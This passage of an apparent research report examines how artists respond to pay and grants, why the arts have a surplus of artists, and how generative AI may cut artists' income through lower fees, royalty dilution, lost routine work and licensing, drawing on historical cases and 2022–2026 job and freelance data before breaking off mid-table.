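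Artists who also want a car or a holiday may react differently to higher pay in another job. Popovic (2009) explains in *Dynamic Model of Arts Labor Supply* that higher pay draws them towards that job, because they give up more wages for each hour they spend on art. It also raises their income, which lets them spend more time on art. Their hours on art rise only if the second effect is stronger.

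Popovic's main objection is that the model leaves out time. Practice builds skill, so an hour of badly paid work now may raise an artist's pay later. A young painter who earns almost nothing could be investing in a career as well as indulging a preference.

### Do artists buy time for art?

Rengers and Madden tested the model on Australian data from 1993. As Throsby's theory predicts, artists who worked both in and outside the arts spent more time on art when their outside wage was higher. Doubling that wage went with 2.6 more hours of art a week for writers, painters and other creators, and 3.1 more for performers. These increases are small for such a large change in pay, but many of these artists weren't making art for the money. After expenses, creators lost an average of A$1.35 for every hour they spent on their art.

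Other results didn't fit the model. It predicts that artists will spend more time on their art when it pays better, but those whose art paid twice as well spent about six fewer hours a week on it. Part of this difference may come from misreported hours. Hourly wages are calculated by dividing earnings by hours, so artists who overstate their hours appear both to work more and to earn less per hour. Rengers and Madden also found that an additional hour of art brought in about as much as an additional hour of other work, which conflicts with the assumption that art pays less. They suggest that many artists take other jobs because they can't get enough paid work in the arts.

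American artists seem to respond to pay too, though often only slightly. Robinson and Montgomery (2000) studied a non-random sample of 4,010 of them, who spent much of their time on art but earned most of their income elsewhere.

Grants offer a more direct test, since they also reduce how much other work an artist needs. A New York program paid 2,400 low-income artists, chosen by weighted lottery, $1,000 a month for 18 months. *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model* (Noonan and Woronkowicz, 2026) compared them with applicants who were not selected. Recipients spent 3.9 more hours a week on art than the comparison group, which averaged 19.4 hours, and 2.4 fewer hours on work outside the arts.

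That supports the idea that artists prefer making art, but not the strict model. Recipients' earnings from outside work fell by about $3,700 a year, less than a third of the $12,000 they received, so on average they didn't use all of the money to replace outside work with time for art. Noonan and Woronkowicz note that total earnings fell by about $11,600, close to the size of the grant, as the model predicts, but this estimate is so imprecise that the true change could be anything from a fall of about $32,000 to a rise of about $9,000.

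Ireland tried something similar, paying 2,000 artists and creative workers €325 a week for three years. The Government of Ireland's *Early research findings of Basic Income for the Arts pilot scheme* describes the pilot as a randomised trial, which makes the comparison between recipients and the control group more trustworthy. After two years, recipients were spending 11 more hours a week on their creative practice than the control group, according to the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts*. Novara Media's *Ireland's Basic Income for Artists Has Been a Runaway Success* adds that they did only 3.5 fewer hours of work outside the arts. Most of the extra time must have come from elsewhere, such as leisure or looking for work, whereas Throsby's model treats total working time as fixed.

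The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* reports that the Irish artists also earned over €500 more a month from art, while their other earnings fell by around €280. Artists in New York had no measurable gain in art income. The Irish payments were larger and lasted longer, which may have given artists time to turn practice into sales, as Popovic's argument would suggest. Both studies rely on artists' own reports, and recipients had some reason to exaggerate how much art the payments had helped them make.

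### Oversupply and the rewards of being an artist

Low pay normally drives people out of an occupation until employers have to raise wages. In the arts this seems to happen slowly, if at all, partly because nobody knows in advance who will succeed.

Suppose an ordinary job pays $50,000 a year, while one new actor in ten earns $230,000 and the other nine earn $20,000, for an average of $41,000. Someone who values acting itself at $9,000 a year or more would be willing to try it. So would someone who doesn't enjoy acting but believes her chance of success is one in five, because she expects an average of $62,000. In both cases, the most likely result is $20,000. Formal training does little to discourage people who overrate their chances, since they find out how good they are mainly by doing the work.

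Companies also have reasons to encourage this. Publishers and film producers can't reliably predict hits, so it helps them to release many different works and see which sell. Menger argues that artists' commitment and this overproduction together cause the lasting surplus of artists. Hiring by the project shifts much of the risk to artists, since a producer doesn't have to keep paying the cast when a film fails.

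*Uncertainty and Investment in Human Capital in the Arts* raises the opposite possibility, that risk deters people from training as artists and leaves society with too few. Persistently low pay points more towards a surplus of artists, though it doesn't prove one.

Hans Abbing, an economist and visual artist, puts more weight on what artists get besides money. In *Support for artists*, he cites a review by Gregory Wassall and Neil Alper which found that artists typically earn about 30 percent less than people in comparable professions. Another study that Alper and Wassall worked on found more poverty among American artists than in any other professional or technical group. In the Netherlands, 40 percent of visual artists didn't cover their costs, even with subsidies. People kept becoming artists anyway, drawn by private satisfaction, status and recognition from their peers.

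There is some evidence for these rewards. *Happiness in the Arts* (Bille et al., 2013) used international surveys to study artists' job satisfaction. Noonan and Woronkowicz cite it as showing that artists are more satisfied than other workers, even after allowing for differences such as income and hours. In 2024, Throsby was still arguing that Australian artists "take an income hit because of the satisfaction they get", in Macquarie University's *Creative work still doesn't pay the bills*.

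If artists' job satisfaction fully makes up for their lost pay, it is odd to speak of oversupply. Rengers and Madden credit this objection to the economist Glenn Withers, who thought artists might have freely chosen a life with low income. Abbing only partly agrees. He thinks poverty in the arts is partly "compensated", but that young people also enter with false ideas about their chances of recognition. Those who expected admiration and got neither admiration nor money are not compensated in this way. Job satisfaction surveys can easily miss them, because they may have already quit.

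Abbing's most controversial claim is that subsidies increase the number of artists but leave typical incomes about the same. When the Dutch government gave him a large grant, he stopped painting commissioned portraits, so his income didn't rise, and a newcomer took over his small share of the portrait market. From 1949, a Dutch scheme obliged local authorities to buy work from low-income artists. Enrolment at art colleges grew faster than at other vocational schools, but its growth fell below average when the government wound the scheme down between 1983 and 1987. Many former participants left the arts over the following decade.

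The timing supports Abbing's view that money attracts artists, but it doesn't show that incomes stayed flat, and Abbing concedes that the data on artist numbers are poor. The rise in recipients' art income under the Irish scheme doesn't refute him, because his argument depends on money attracting newcomers, and a temporary scheme with 2,000 places would attract few.

### What if making a work became much cheaper?

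Cost disease predicts a widening price gap between live and reproducible art. A tool that lets an illustrator finish a picture in a tenth of the time raises her productivity in a way that isn't possible for a quartet, so pictures should become cheaper relative to concerts. The theory doesn't predict whether the illustrator will earn more, which depends on how many more pictures people buy at the lower price.

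Rosen's and Adler's theories differ on what happens to inequality if generative AI helps weaker artists produce work nearly as good as the best. Rosen's theory implies that stars lose some of their advantage, because audiences have closer substitutes. In Adler's theory, stars can keep their lead even when everyone's work is equally good, and a large increase in new work might strengthen it as people fall back on names they know. If AI mostly helps the best artists produce more, both theories allow them to pull further ahead.

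Throsby's and Abbing's theories differ on whether artists leave when pay falls. Suppose cheaper production halves what art pays, as in the fourth row of the table. In Throsby's strict work-preference model, the artist stays but cuts her art from 25 hours a week to 16.7, and her income from it falls by two-thirds. Abbing's reasoning, applied in reverse, implies that less money leads to fewer artists, with smaller changes in the earnings of those who remain. Cheaper tools would also let in people who previously couldn't finish a song or an illustration, so the number of works could grow while professionals leave. If a tool takes over the part of the work that artists enjoy, they have less reason to accept low pay under both theories.

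The two approaches also predict different effects if AI lowers pay in artists' other jobs. When the outside wage in the example falls from $16 to $14, the artist again cuts her art to 16.7 hours, because she needs more paid work to cover the same bills. But someone choosing a career gives up less by taking a chance on art when other jobs pay less. Established artists could therefore have less time for their art just as more newcomers compete with them.

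## How could generative models reduce artists' income?

Generative models can reduce an artist's income even if she keeps all her clients. Besides taking commissions, they can push down fees, spread the same spending over more works and replace the routine jobs that pay for personal projects. Artists also miss out on licence fees when companies train models on their work without paying. But artists may gain by working faster, finding new buyers or charging for the use of their work in training. The overall effect depends mainly on how much more creative work people buy when it gets cheaper and whether they still need an artist to make it.

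### Lost commissions and lower fees

An artist loses a commission when a client generates the work instead of hiring her. The generated work only has to be good enough for its purpose, and a picture for a blog post doesn't have to be as good as the cover of a novel.

An illustrator can also lose income when a client still hires her. Suppose a publisher values a cover at $1,000 and pays her $600 for it, though she would accept as little as $300. The publisher then finds that it can spend $100 on staff time and an image model to produce a cover it values at $700, for a net gain of $600. It will now pay her at most $400, because at any higher fee it would gain more from the generated cover. Her fee falls by at least a third, but a count of commissions would not show the loss because she keeps the commission. If a better model produces covers worth $850 to the publisher at the same cost, the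 most it will pay her falls to $250, which is less than she would accept, and she loses the commission.

*What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to musicians who license their songs to an AI company. A musician signs only if the deal is worth at least what she could earn without it. As the company licenses more catalogues and its model improves, AI-made songs take some of her sales, so she would earn less without a deal and will accept worse terms. Each musician who signs therefore weakens the bargaining position of those who haven't. Cinemas' switch to recorded scores had a similar effect. *Harvard business reports* (1930) noted that sound films "had weakened the bargaining power of musicians" in San Francisco and elsewhere.

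### Dilution and the royalty pool

Dilution is a fall in income per work because the number of works grows faster than the money spent on them. It can happen even if the new works are no better than the old ones. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) gives the example of thousands of AI-generated romance novels, which would take sales from human authors and make their books harder to find. Meta objected that competition from works of the same type isn't a harm that counts against fair use, the legal defence for unlicensed copying. But novelists would lose the same sales whether or not Meta is right about the law. There is already some evidence of dilution in the book market. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) found that revenue per book had fallen.

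The effect is easiest to calculate in music streaming, where services divide a pool of royalties among works by how much people play each one. Spotify pays out roughly two-thirds of its music revenue as royalties. If a musician gets 1 percent of the streams in a country, her label or distributor gets 1 percent of the recording royalties there and pays her what her contract specifies.

Suppose human musicians receive the whole of a $100 million pool, and AI tracks then take 10 percent of plays. The humans' income falls to $90 million. To bring it back to $100 million, the pool would have to grow to about $111 million, or by 11 percent. More generally, if AI tracks take a share s of plays, the pool has to grow by **s/(1 − s)**:

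| AI share of plays | Human income if the pool stays the same | Pool growth needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −5% | 5% |
| 10% | −10% | 11% |
| 25% | −25% | 33% |
| 50% | −50% | 100% |

Worldwide revenue from recorded music grew by 6.4 percent in 2025, according to the *Global Music Report 2026* (2026) from IFPI, the record industry's trade body. At that rate, a pool would grow by 11 percent in less than two years, and human musicians would again earn what they did before dilution. But if the pool would have grown anyway, they would still be earning 10 percent less than they would have without the AI tracks, so rising revenue doesn't show that dilution is harmless.

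Musicians can lose income to AI tracks even if people play their songs as often as before. Most streaming services use a pro-rata rule, which pools subscribers' money and divides it by share of total plays. If listeners play AI tracks only when they would otherwise have had no music on, human musicians' share of plays falls, and so does their share of the money. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) compares this rule with a user-centric one, which divides each subscriber's payment among the artists she plays. Suppose two subscribers each pay in $7, and one plays 100 human songs while the other plays 300 AI tracks. Human musicians get a quarter of the $14, or $3.50, under pro-rata and $7 under the user-centric rule. The choice of rule matters less if AI listening is evenly spread. If every subscriber gave 10 percent of her plays to AI tracks, human musicians would lose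 10 percent under either rule.

AI tracks that nobody plays take nothing from the royalty pool. Since April 2024, Spotify has also excluded tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months from recording royalties, which makes it harder to earn small amounts from each of a huge number of uploads. Fraudsters can get around both limits by faking streams. Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician charged in 2024, used thousands of bot accounts to play AI-generated songs. The Copyright Office puts the royalties at more than $10 million, and under the pro-rata system that money comes out of other musicians' royalties.

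### Routine jobs and unpaid training

Many artists support their personal work with routine creative jobs, such as product pictures, advertising copy or background music. Models can probably replace this routine work more easily than personal work, because the client wants something serviceable and seldom cares who made it. An illustrator might earn $18,000 a year from product pictures and $6,000 from picture books. If models take half of her routine work, she loses $9,000, or 37.5 percent of her income, even if her books sell as well as ever. As in Throsby's strict model, she may then have less time for the next book. Many newcomers also practise and meet clients through routine jobs, so losing these jobs could reduce artists' incomes years later.

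When an artist's work is used to train a model without payment, she loses a licence fee she might have charged, rather than income she was already receiving, and her work helps to build a competitor. The Copyright Office treats both the lost fee and the competition as possible market harm. It adds that models can imitate an artist's style, which copyright doesn't protect in itself.

Artists may miss out on only a small fee when a company trains a model on their work without paying. Meta has argued in court that no individual text materially improves its model. If that is right, an AI company could do without any artist who asked for a high fee. Even if a company paid $1 billion for 100 million pictures, an artist who had made 200 of them would get only $2,000. She could lose more than that every year to competition from the finished model.

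### Faster production and new buyers

An illustrator who uses a generative model to finish covers in half the time and charges the same fee doubles her hourly pay. This is unlikely to last, since other illustrators can use the same tools and undercut her. Once fees fall, illustrators as a group gain only if buyers order enough extra work.

How much extra they order depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Let h be the hours needed per work, relative to before. If labour is the only cost, hourly pay stays the same and prices follow costs, then the price also becomes h times what it was. With a constant elasticity, the number of works sold becomes h^(−ε) times what it was. Total hours are the hours per work multiplied by the number of works:

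**h × h^(−ε) = h^(1−ε)**

Here are the results when a tool halves the time per work, and when it cuts it to a tenth:

| Elasticity (ε) | Works sold, time halved | Total hours, time halved | Total hours, time cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141% | 71% | 32% |
| 1 | 200% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 283% | 141% | 316% |

When ε is 0.5, buyers order 41 percent more works, but each takes half as long, so artists' total hours fall by 29 percent. When ε is 1.5, their hours rise by 41 percent. Total pay changes by the same proportion as hours because hourly pay is fixed in the model. A faster tool makes either change larger.

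Elasticity probably varies a lot between kinds of creative work. A café that has never paid for an illustration might order several at $20 each, while a publisher needs one cover per book at almost any price. Elasticity can also change over time. *AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) uses such changes to explain why employment in textiles, steel and cars rose for decades as machines saved labour, and later fell. Bessen explains in VoxEU that the average adult in the early nineteenth century had only one set of clothes, so cheaper cloth greatly increased sales. By the mid-twentieth century most people had full closets, and further price cuts had much less effect. Readers and listeners have limited time, so demand for novels and songs may already be closer to this second stage.

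The formula's main weakness is that it assumes an artist makes every work. A tool that lets an illustrator finish a cover in a tenth of the time may also let the publisher make it without her. If artists make only a share s of the works, their total hours become s × h^(1−ε). In the favourable case, with time halved and an elasticity of 1.5, artists work fewer hours than before once buyers make more than 29 percent of the works themselves. With time halved and an elasticity of 0.5, artists keep 35 percent of their original hours if buyers make half of the works.

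Newcomers using cheap tools can also push down hourly pay and take much of the extra work, so artists who were already in the market could earn less even if total hours rise. Prices may fall by a smaller percentage than the time needed to create a work, since the price of a novel, for example, covers printing, editing and selling as well as writing, and companies may keep some of the savings.

There is good evidence that generative AI can bring new buyers to a market while human artists lose sales. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large stock image platform that began accepting AI images in December 2022, except for subjects where brand names created legal problems. They used difference-in-differences to compare the subjects open to AI with those that stayed closed. Total sales rose by 39 percent and the number of active sellers by 88 percent. But the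 number of sellers offering non-AI images fell by about 23 percent, and sales of those images also fell substantially, an effect economists call crowding out.

Goldberg and Lam attribute the extra sales to greater variety and better images. A price cut can't explain them, because the platform's prices didn't change. But supply grew faster than sales, so any given image became less likely to sell.

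### Licensing fees

Artists could also earn money by licensing their work for training. The contract might offer a fixed fee, a royalty on what the model earns, or both. *What's a Credit Worth?* notes that musicians who are short of cash value steady payments, which makes a fixed fee attractive, but the fee won't grow if the model succeeds.

In music, much of the money from AI developers would reach artists through record companies, some of which already license music to these developers. Rechardt (2025), in *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry*, reports that labels paid 34.8 percent of their revenue to artists in 2023. If labels split AI fees the same way, artists would receive about $35 of every $100 a developer paid them.

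Licensing training data could also increase displacement. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells pictures by two creators, one better than the other, alongside AI pictures trained on the work of both. The platform sets the prices, and a creator who leaves also withdraws her work from the training data.

If the platform doesn't pay for training, the weaker of the two creators stays only while sales of her pictures cover her costs. The platform wants her data, so it keeps the price of human pictures low enough to preserve her sales. If it has to share its AI revenue with creators, that money alone is enough to keep her there. The platform then raises the price of human pictures, customers switch to AI, and she sells nothing. Both creators still earn more than they would without the payments, but customers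 are worse off. The AI pictures are no better or cheaper in this case, so the payments alone cause the extra switching to AI.

This theoretical result depends on creators being able to withdraw their data. That might be realistic for a stock image platform with renewable licences, but it is much less realistic for a company that has already trained an AI model on an artist's work and can keep using the model after she objects. Such a company already has no reason to protect her sales, so paying her wouldn't make it protect them less. Even so, the theoretical model shows that licensing can support artists' incomes while they lose their audience. Artists who accept low pay because they want people to see their work might not find that worthwhile.

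### Cinema musicians after sound film

American cinemas employed about 20,000 musicians to accompany silent films in 1928, according to *The Birth of the Talkies*, and about half of them lost their jobs over the next two years or so as sound films spread. Meanwhile, Fox's general manager said in July 1929 that cinemas were doing 30 percent more business than the year before.

The Depression began during the same period, so national figures can't show how many of the lost jobs were due to sound film. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) tried to isolate the effect of sound film by studying Washington, D.C., where it believed the Depression had been milder than in any other city of its size. By mid-1930, every cinema there had sound equipment. The cinemas for white audiences cut 108 of their 178 musicians, including relief players, and those for Black audiences cut 21 of 23.

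Projectionists did much better. Their numbers hardly changed, but because of the new sound equipment, 34 assistants who had earned about $15 a week became full operators earning at least $40. Songwriters also gained, because studios needed theme songs and musicals. George and Ira Gershwin accepted a $100,000 contract from Fox at the end of 1929.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also traced what had happened to 101 of the white musicians who lost their cinema jobs:

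| Outcome | Musicians |
|---|---|
| Full-time work in music | 11 |
| Part-time work in music | 19 |
| Work in another field | 21 |
| Left Washington | 20 |
| No work, supported by family | 13 |
| No work and no support | 9 |
| Unknown | 8 |

Some of those who left found jobs elsewhere, but only 11 are known to have found full-time music work in the city. Radio work was growing but replaced little of the lost income. One local station used 81 musicians in four weeks of April 1931 and paid them an average of about $63 each for the whole period, while cinema musicians typically earned $75 to $90 a week.

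### Recorded music after Napster

File-sharing services such as Napster, which appeared in 1999, let people download songs without paying. In 2016, even after strong growth in streaming, American revenue from recorded music was still half its 1999 level (Fortune, 2017). Worldwide revenue reached a low of $13.1 billion in 2014, then rose every year to $31.7 billion in 2025 (Music Business Worldwide, *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI's Global Music Report 2026*, 2026). The 2025 figure is a record only before adjusting for inflation.

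British figures show how the losses were divided. The Intellectual Property Office (2021) used average royalty rates to estimate who received the revenue from physical sales, downloads and streaming, in 2019 prices:

| | 2000 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Featured artists and studio producers | £348m | £205m | −41% |
| Record companies | £1,360m | £670m | −51% |
| Composers and lyricists | £187m | £150m | −20% |
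| Music publishers | £60m | £50m | −17% |

Everyone lost income, but record companies lost the most, and songwriters' share of the total rose from about 10 to 14 percent. More musicians now compete for the remaining income because streaming lets almost anyone release a song. Just over half of the musicians in the Office's survey usually released their own recordings.

Labels' payments to artists have since grown, by 107 percent between 2016 and 2023 according to Rechardt, the chief legal officer of IFPI, which represents the labels. However, that period starts soon after the low point, and the total doesn't show what a typical musician gets.

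Most musicians probably had little income to lose from file sharing. The Intellectual Property Office found no evidence that large numbers of them had ever earned a substantial income from recordings, even in the 1990s. Their main sources of income from music were live performance and teaching. Politano (2026) argues in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* that recordings increasingly became advertisements for concerts and merchandise.

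Illustrators and novelists have no obvious equivalent of a concert tour, and touring may help musicians less against generative AI than it did against free downloads. Some people who downloaded a band's album for free later bought tickets, but people who listen to AI tracks instead may never hear of the band.

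## What do jobs, wages and freelance data show?

Through 2024, American artists in the occupations most exposed to language models earned about as much relative to other artists as they had before ChatGPT. Meanwhile, clients on freelance platforms posted far fewer writing and image jobs. American creative industries have lost more than 200,000 jobs since 2022, although film and publishing had other serious problems. These findings are compatible because wage data mostly cover people who still have work, while much of the early damage seems to be lost commissions.

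### Did pay fall in the most exposed occupations?

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) uses data from 2017 to 2024 to compare artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to language models. If the models were taking work from artists, pay and employment in the more exposed occupations should have fallen behind after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

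The study takes its measure of exposure from an index that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. The index starts from O*NET, a federal database that lists the tasks in each occupation. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that a task counts as highly exposed if a language model could do it at least as well as a person in half the time. Weighting the tasks by importance gives each occupation a score, which is roughly the share of its work that a language model could do or speed up. These are some of the scores that appear in an article for the polling company Gallup by Makridis, *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*:

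| Occupation | Exposure score |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 0.70 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 0.54 |
| Art directors, producers and directors, disc jockeys | about 0.50 |
| Craft artists, choreographers | 0.27 to 0.28 |
| Actors | 0.18 |
| Dancers | 0.04 |

Faster tools can bring an artist more work, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70 percent of composers will lose their jobs.

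Makridis looked at pay in two surveys. In a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers, which covers only people on payrolls, earnings grew slightly faster in the more exposed occupations, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the American Community Survey, a Census Bureau survey of households that includes the self-employed, exposed artists' earnings rose modestly in 2023 compared with other artists', and some of the gain faded in 2024.

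The employment results are less clear. Some highly exposed occupations had modestly weaker job growth than less exposed ones in 2023, but only in some versions of the analysis.

Hours changed more than pay did. Compared with other artists, those in exposed occupations began working longer hours in 2022 and were still doing so in 2024. If their earnings gain faded while their hours stayed up, they may have been earning less per hour by the end of the period. But ChatGPT came out only a month before the end of 2022, so it can't have started a rise already visible in that year's data. Something else, perhaps the recovery from the pandemic, must have been affecting the two groups differently, which makes it harder to believe that they would have moved in parallel without AI.

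The earnings estimates are also imprecise. Makridis calls them "somewhat positive" in *Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business) but adds that "the standard errors were high". The study is therefore good evidence against a collapse in exposed artists' pay by 2024, but much weaker evidence against a modest fall.

Makridis also used a Gallup panel that asked workers about AI between 2023 and 2025. About one in four artists said they used it frequently, compared with about one in five workers overall. Artists were more likely than other workers to use it to generate ideas, and they also used it to automate small tasks, pull together information and collaborate. When people in the panel began using AI more, their job satisfaction and burnout changed little on average. Makridis concludes that AI was changing what artists do more than it was harming them. That is reasonable for artists who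 have jobs, but it leaves out clients who use AI instead of hiring an artist, and they are the main reason to expect displacement.

### What could the wage study miss?

The index measures exposure to language models, but image, music and voice models threaten many artists more directly. Actors score only 0.18 because a language model can't perform on stage, even though other models can imitate their voices. The occupational categories are also broad, so illustrators, whose work image models imitate easily, share a federal category with painters and sculptors.

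Errors like these can hide a real loss. Suppose language models reduce earnings by 5 percent in the more exposed group, and image models reduce them by 10 percent for half of the less exposed group. Both groups lose 5 percent on average, so comparing them would show no effect.

Exposure can change over time too. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used a language model to score the tasks in 9.4 million American job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. It found that employers had moved away from exposed work since the third quarter of 2023. About 52 percent of the shift came from advertising different jobs, and 39 percent came from changing the tasks within similar jobs. A fixed index misses those changes in tasks. If a studio stops asking junior animators to draw storyboards and has them correct generated ones, the occupation's score stays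 at 0.54.

The 2025 review adds that exposure indices don't account for what AI costs or whether employers will adopt it. An orchestra could use software to arrange a score but still prefer to pay a composer. Researchers also disagree about whether high exposure means a job will disappear or become more productive. A finding of no average effect could therefore reflect gains in some exposed occupations offsetting losses in others.

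Official figures compiled in Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026) show that payroll data can miss many artists. The employer survey counts 11,220 fine artists and 19,970 special effects artists and animators. The Bureau's employment projections, which include the self-employed, use starting figures of 26,500 and 57,100, respectively. Differences in definitions and dates may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

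The American Community Survey does include freelancers, but its income data lag. Respondents are interviewed throughout the year and report their income over the previous 12 months, so an artist interviewed in January 2023 mostly reported what she had earned before ChatGPT was released. Neither source covers 2025 or 2026, when image, video and music models were much better and more widely used.

Apollo's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026) uses newer data, up to 2025, and classifies all occupations by how much people in them use AI, rather than by what AI could do. It estimates that slower wage growth in the heavy-use occupations costs 5.8 million workers $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each, and finds no effect on employment. Apollo is an investment firm and its study isn't about artists, so this is only weak evidence that artists' pay has fallen. But it suggests that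 a study ending in 2024 may have stopped too early.

### The loss of 200,000 creative jobs

Politano, an economics writer, counted more than 200,000 jobs lost in American creative industries in the four years to September 2026, about 50,000 of them in the final year. The only comparable losses in modern times came around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, but there was no general recession this time.

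Film, television and sound recording lost over 100,000 jobs, which was nearly a third of that industry's total and almost half of all creative jobs lost. Written publishing lost more than 70,000. Broadcasting, streaming and graphic design also shrank after more stable years, while in-person entertainment continued to grow.

These figures cover jobs in creative industries, including many that aren't artistic, such as accounting and electrical work at film companies. They also leave out most freelance writers and illustrators, so they could overstate or understate the loss of artistic work.

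*AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries* (Palmedo, Lutes and Safner, 2026) compares film and sound recording, publishing and broadcasting with the rest of the economy. Between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2024, employment fell by an average of 6.0 percent in these industries and rose by 3.9 percent in others. The two groups had followed parallel trends before generative models came into wide use, so the gap is less likely to be the continuation of an older decline. However, the publishing category includes software companies, and the data again cover only payrolls. Palmedo, Lutes and Safner say their analysis doesn't establish that AI caused the fall.

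The information sector, which includes film, music, publishing and broadcasting, had 2.74 million jobs in November 2026, according to Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026). That was 109,000 fewer than a year earlier, a fall of almost 4 percent. Total American payrolls grew over nearly the same period, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026*.

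But the information sector also includes telecoms, web search and software, so its job losses don't show how many artists lost work. Wolf Street blames the decline on excessive hiring during the pandemic and then on AI, and notes that many of the sector's former workers now do similar work in other sectors. *ChatGPT and Tech Jobs* (Cloud Y, 2026) disputes the common view that ChatGPT caused the sector's losses.

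Film and sound recording lost 3,600 jobs in June 2026 (Manfredi, *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June*, 2026). In November, employment in film and music rose even though employers overall cut 6,000 jobs (Inquisitr, *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%*, 2026). One good month doesn't show that the decline has ended, especially in an industry where employment rises and falls with production schedules.

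### How much of the loss is due to AI?

Politano considers the contrast between digital and in-person work perhaps the clearest sign of AI's influence. AI can make a film clip or write a magazine article but can't perform at a festival, so one would expect this contrast if AI were taking jobs. But other causes would produce it too. Audiences have been moving from television and magazines to social media creators, which hurts established digital media but not theatres. Live entertainment was also still recovering from the pandemic in 2022, so some of its growth would have happened anyway.

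In film, the timing points mainly to causes other than AI. Streaming services were spending heavily on new series in 2022, so a four-year comparison starts near a peak. Strikes by writers and actors then halted much of Hollywood's production in 2023. Video models could make only short, crude clips in those years, so they can't have directly replaced many film workers.

But the strikes ended in November 2023, so they don't directly explain the low in film employment in the summer of 2026. Mergers between studios and the move of production to other countries may explain some of the later losses. When a studio films a series in Britain instead of California, American jobs disappear for reasons other than AI. AI has probably contributed more since video models improved, by doing some production work and by supplying online videos that compete for viewers' time. None of the job figures can separate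 these effects.

In publishing, newspapers and magazines have been losing jobs for decades, so AI could be responsible for at most the part of the 70,000 losses that exceeds this trend. Company statements are also weak evidence. Politano points out that media firms have reasons to hide their use of AI, because it can anger the public and weaken their claim to copyright.

Graphic design is a better place to look for an effect, because image models can already do much of the work and the industry had no major strike. Adobe reports that the number of graphic designers on American payrolls fell 7.7 percent, from 214,260 in May 2024 to 197,830 in May 2025. Their median pay roughly kept up with inflation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected that employment would grow 2.1 percent from 2024 to 2034.

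This pattern of fewer jobs at about the same pay could result from employers using AI instead of filling vacancies, but also from companies cutting their marketing budgets or sending design work abroad. The evidence is suggestive, and probably the most worrying of the official figures for artists.

Pay in other occupations doesn't closely follow exposure to AI. Between 2015 and 2025, median pay rose by 17 percent in real terms for special effects artists and animators, who have one of the higher exposure scores. It fell by 10 percent for film and video editors and by 12 percent for fine artists. Fine artists' median pay dropped by 8.4 percent in the last year, before adjusting for inflation, but the group is so small that one year's change may be noise.

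### Freelance platforms

Clients on freelance platforms often hire for a single article or picture, so they can cut back on hiring long before an employer would dismiss anyone. Researchers can see the drop in job posts within weeks, whereas official earnings data take a year or more to appear.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, compared freelancers in more and less exposed occupations on one online platform, before and after ChatGPT appeared. Those in more exposed occupations got about 2 percent fewer jobs and earned about 5 percent less a month. According to *From Producing to Validating* (2026), top-rated freelancers in the study were no better protected than others, and there was some evidence they did worse.

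Demirci, Hannane and Zhu compared clients' job posts for work that AI could easily do with posts for work that depends more on manual skills. Writing and coding posts fell by 21 percent within eight months of ChatGPT's release, and posts for image work fell by 17 percent after image generators came out, according to *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026).

Teutloff and colleagues sorted posts by skill and judged whether ChatGPT could replace each skill, complement it or leave it unaffected. Demand for replaceable skills, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent relative to its expected trend. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) adds that the sharpest falls were in short-term jobs and that novices lost out. Demand for some complementary skills, such as building chatbots, held steady or grew, but translators who can't program are unlikely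 to benefit.

The 21 percent fall in posts and the 2 percent fall in jobs per freelancer can both be accurate. The studies used different comparison groups, some posts never lead to a hire, and the number of freelancers can change. If 100 freelancers share 1,000 jobs a month and the total drops to 800, the average falls 20 percent, from 10 jobs each to 8. If 15 of them leave, the other 85 average about 9.4 jobs each, only 6 percent fewer than before.

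Freelancers seem to leave the market too slowly to prevent competition from rising. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) estimates that ChatGPT reduced the value of transactions in affected markets by 31.5 percent. Demand fell at once, while the supply of freelancers fell slowly and by less. The paper attributes this to AI making freelancers more productive, so that they tolerate stronger competition before giving up.

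These studies give fairly good evidence that generative models reduced demand for some online creative work, because demand fell soon after the models were released and fell most where they were most capable. The studies are less useful for estimating the effect on artists in general. Freelance platforms handle many small, remote jobs for clients who may not care who does the work, and novelists and portrait painters seldom find work this way. Most of the findings also cover only the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, when the models were far weaker than they are now.

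### What has happened on the platforms since?

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares how people use ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork, a large freelance platform, and extends the evidence to mid-2026. The researchers work for OpenAI and for Upwork. Content writing made up over 14 percent of the sampled ChatGPT conversations but just over 1 percent of Upwork posts. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as posts overall.

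The table below shows how four kinds of creative work changed as a share of all Upwork posts:

| Type of work | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
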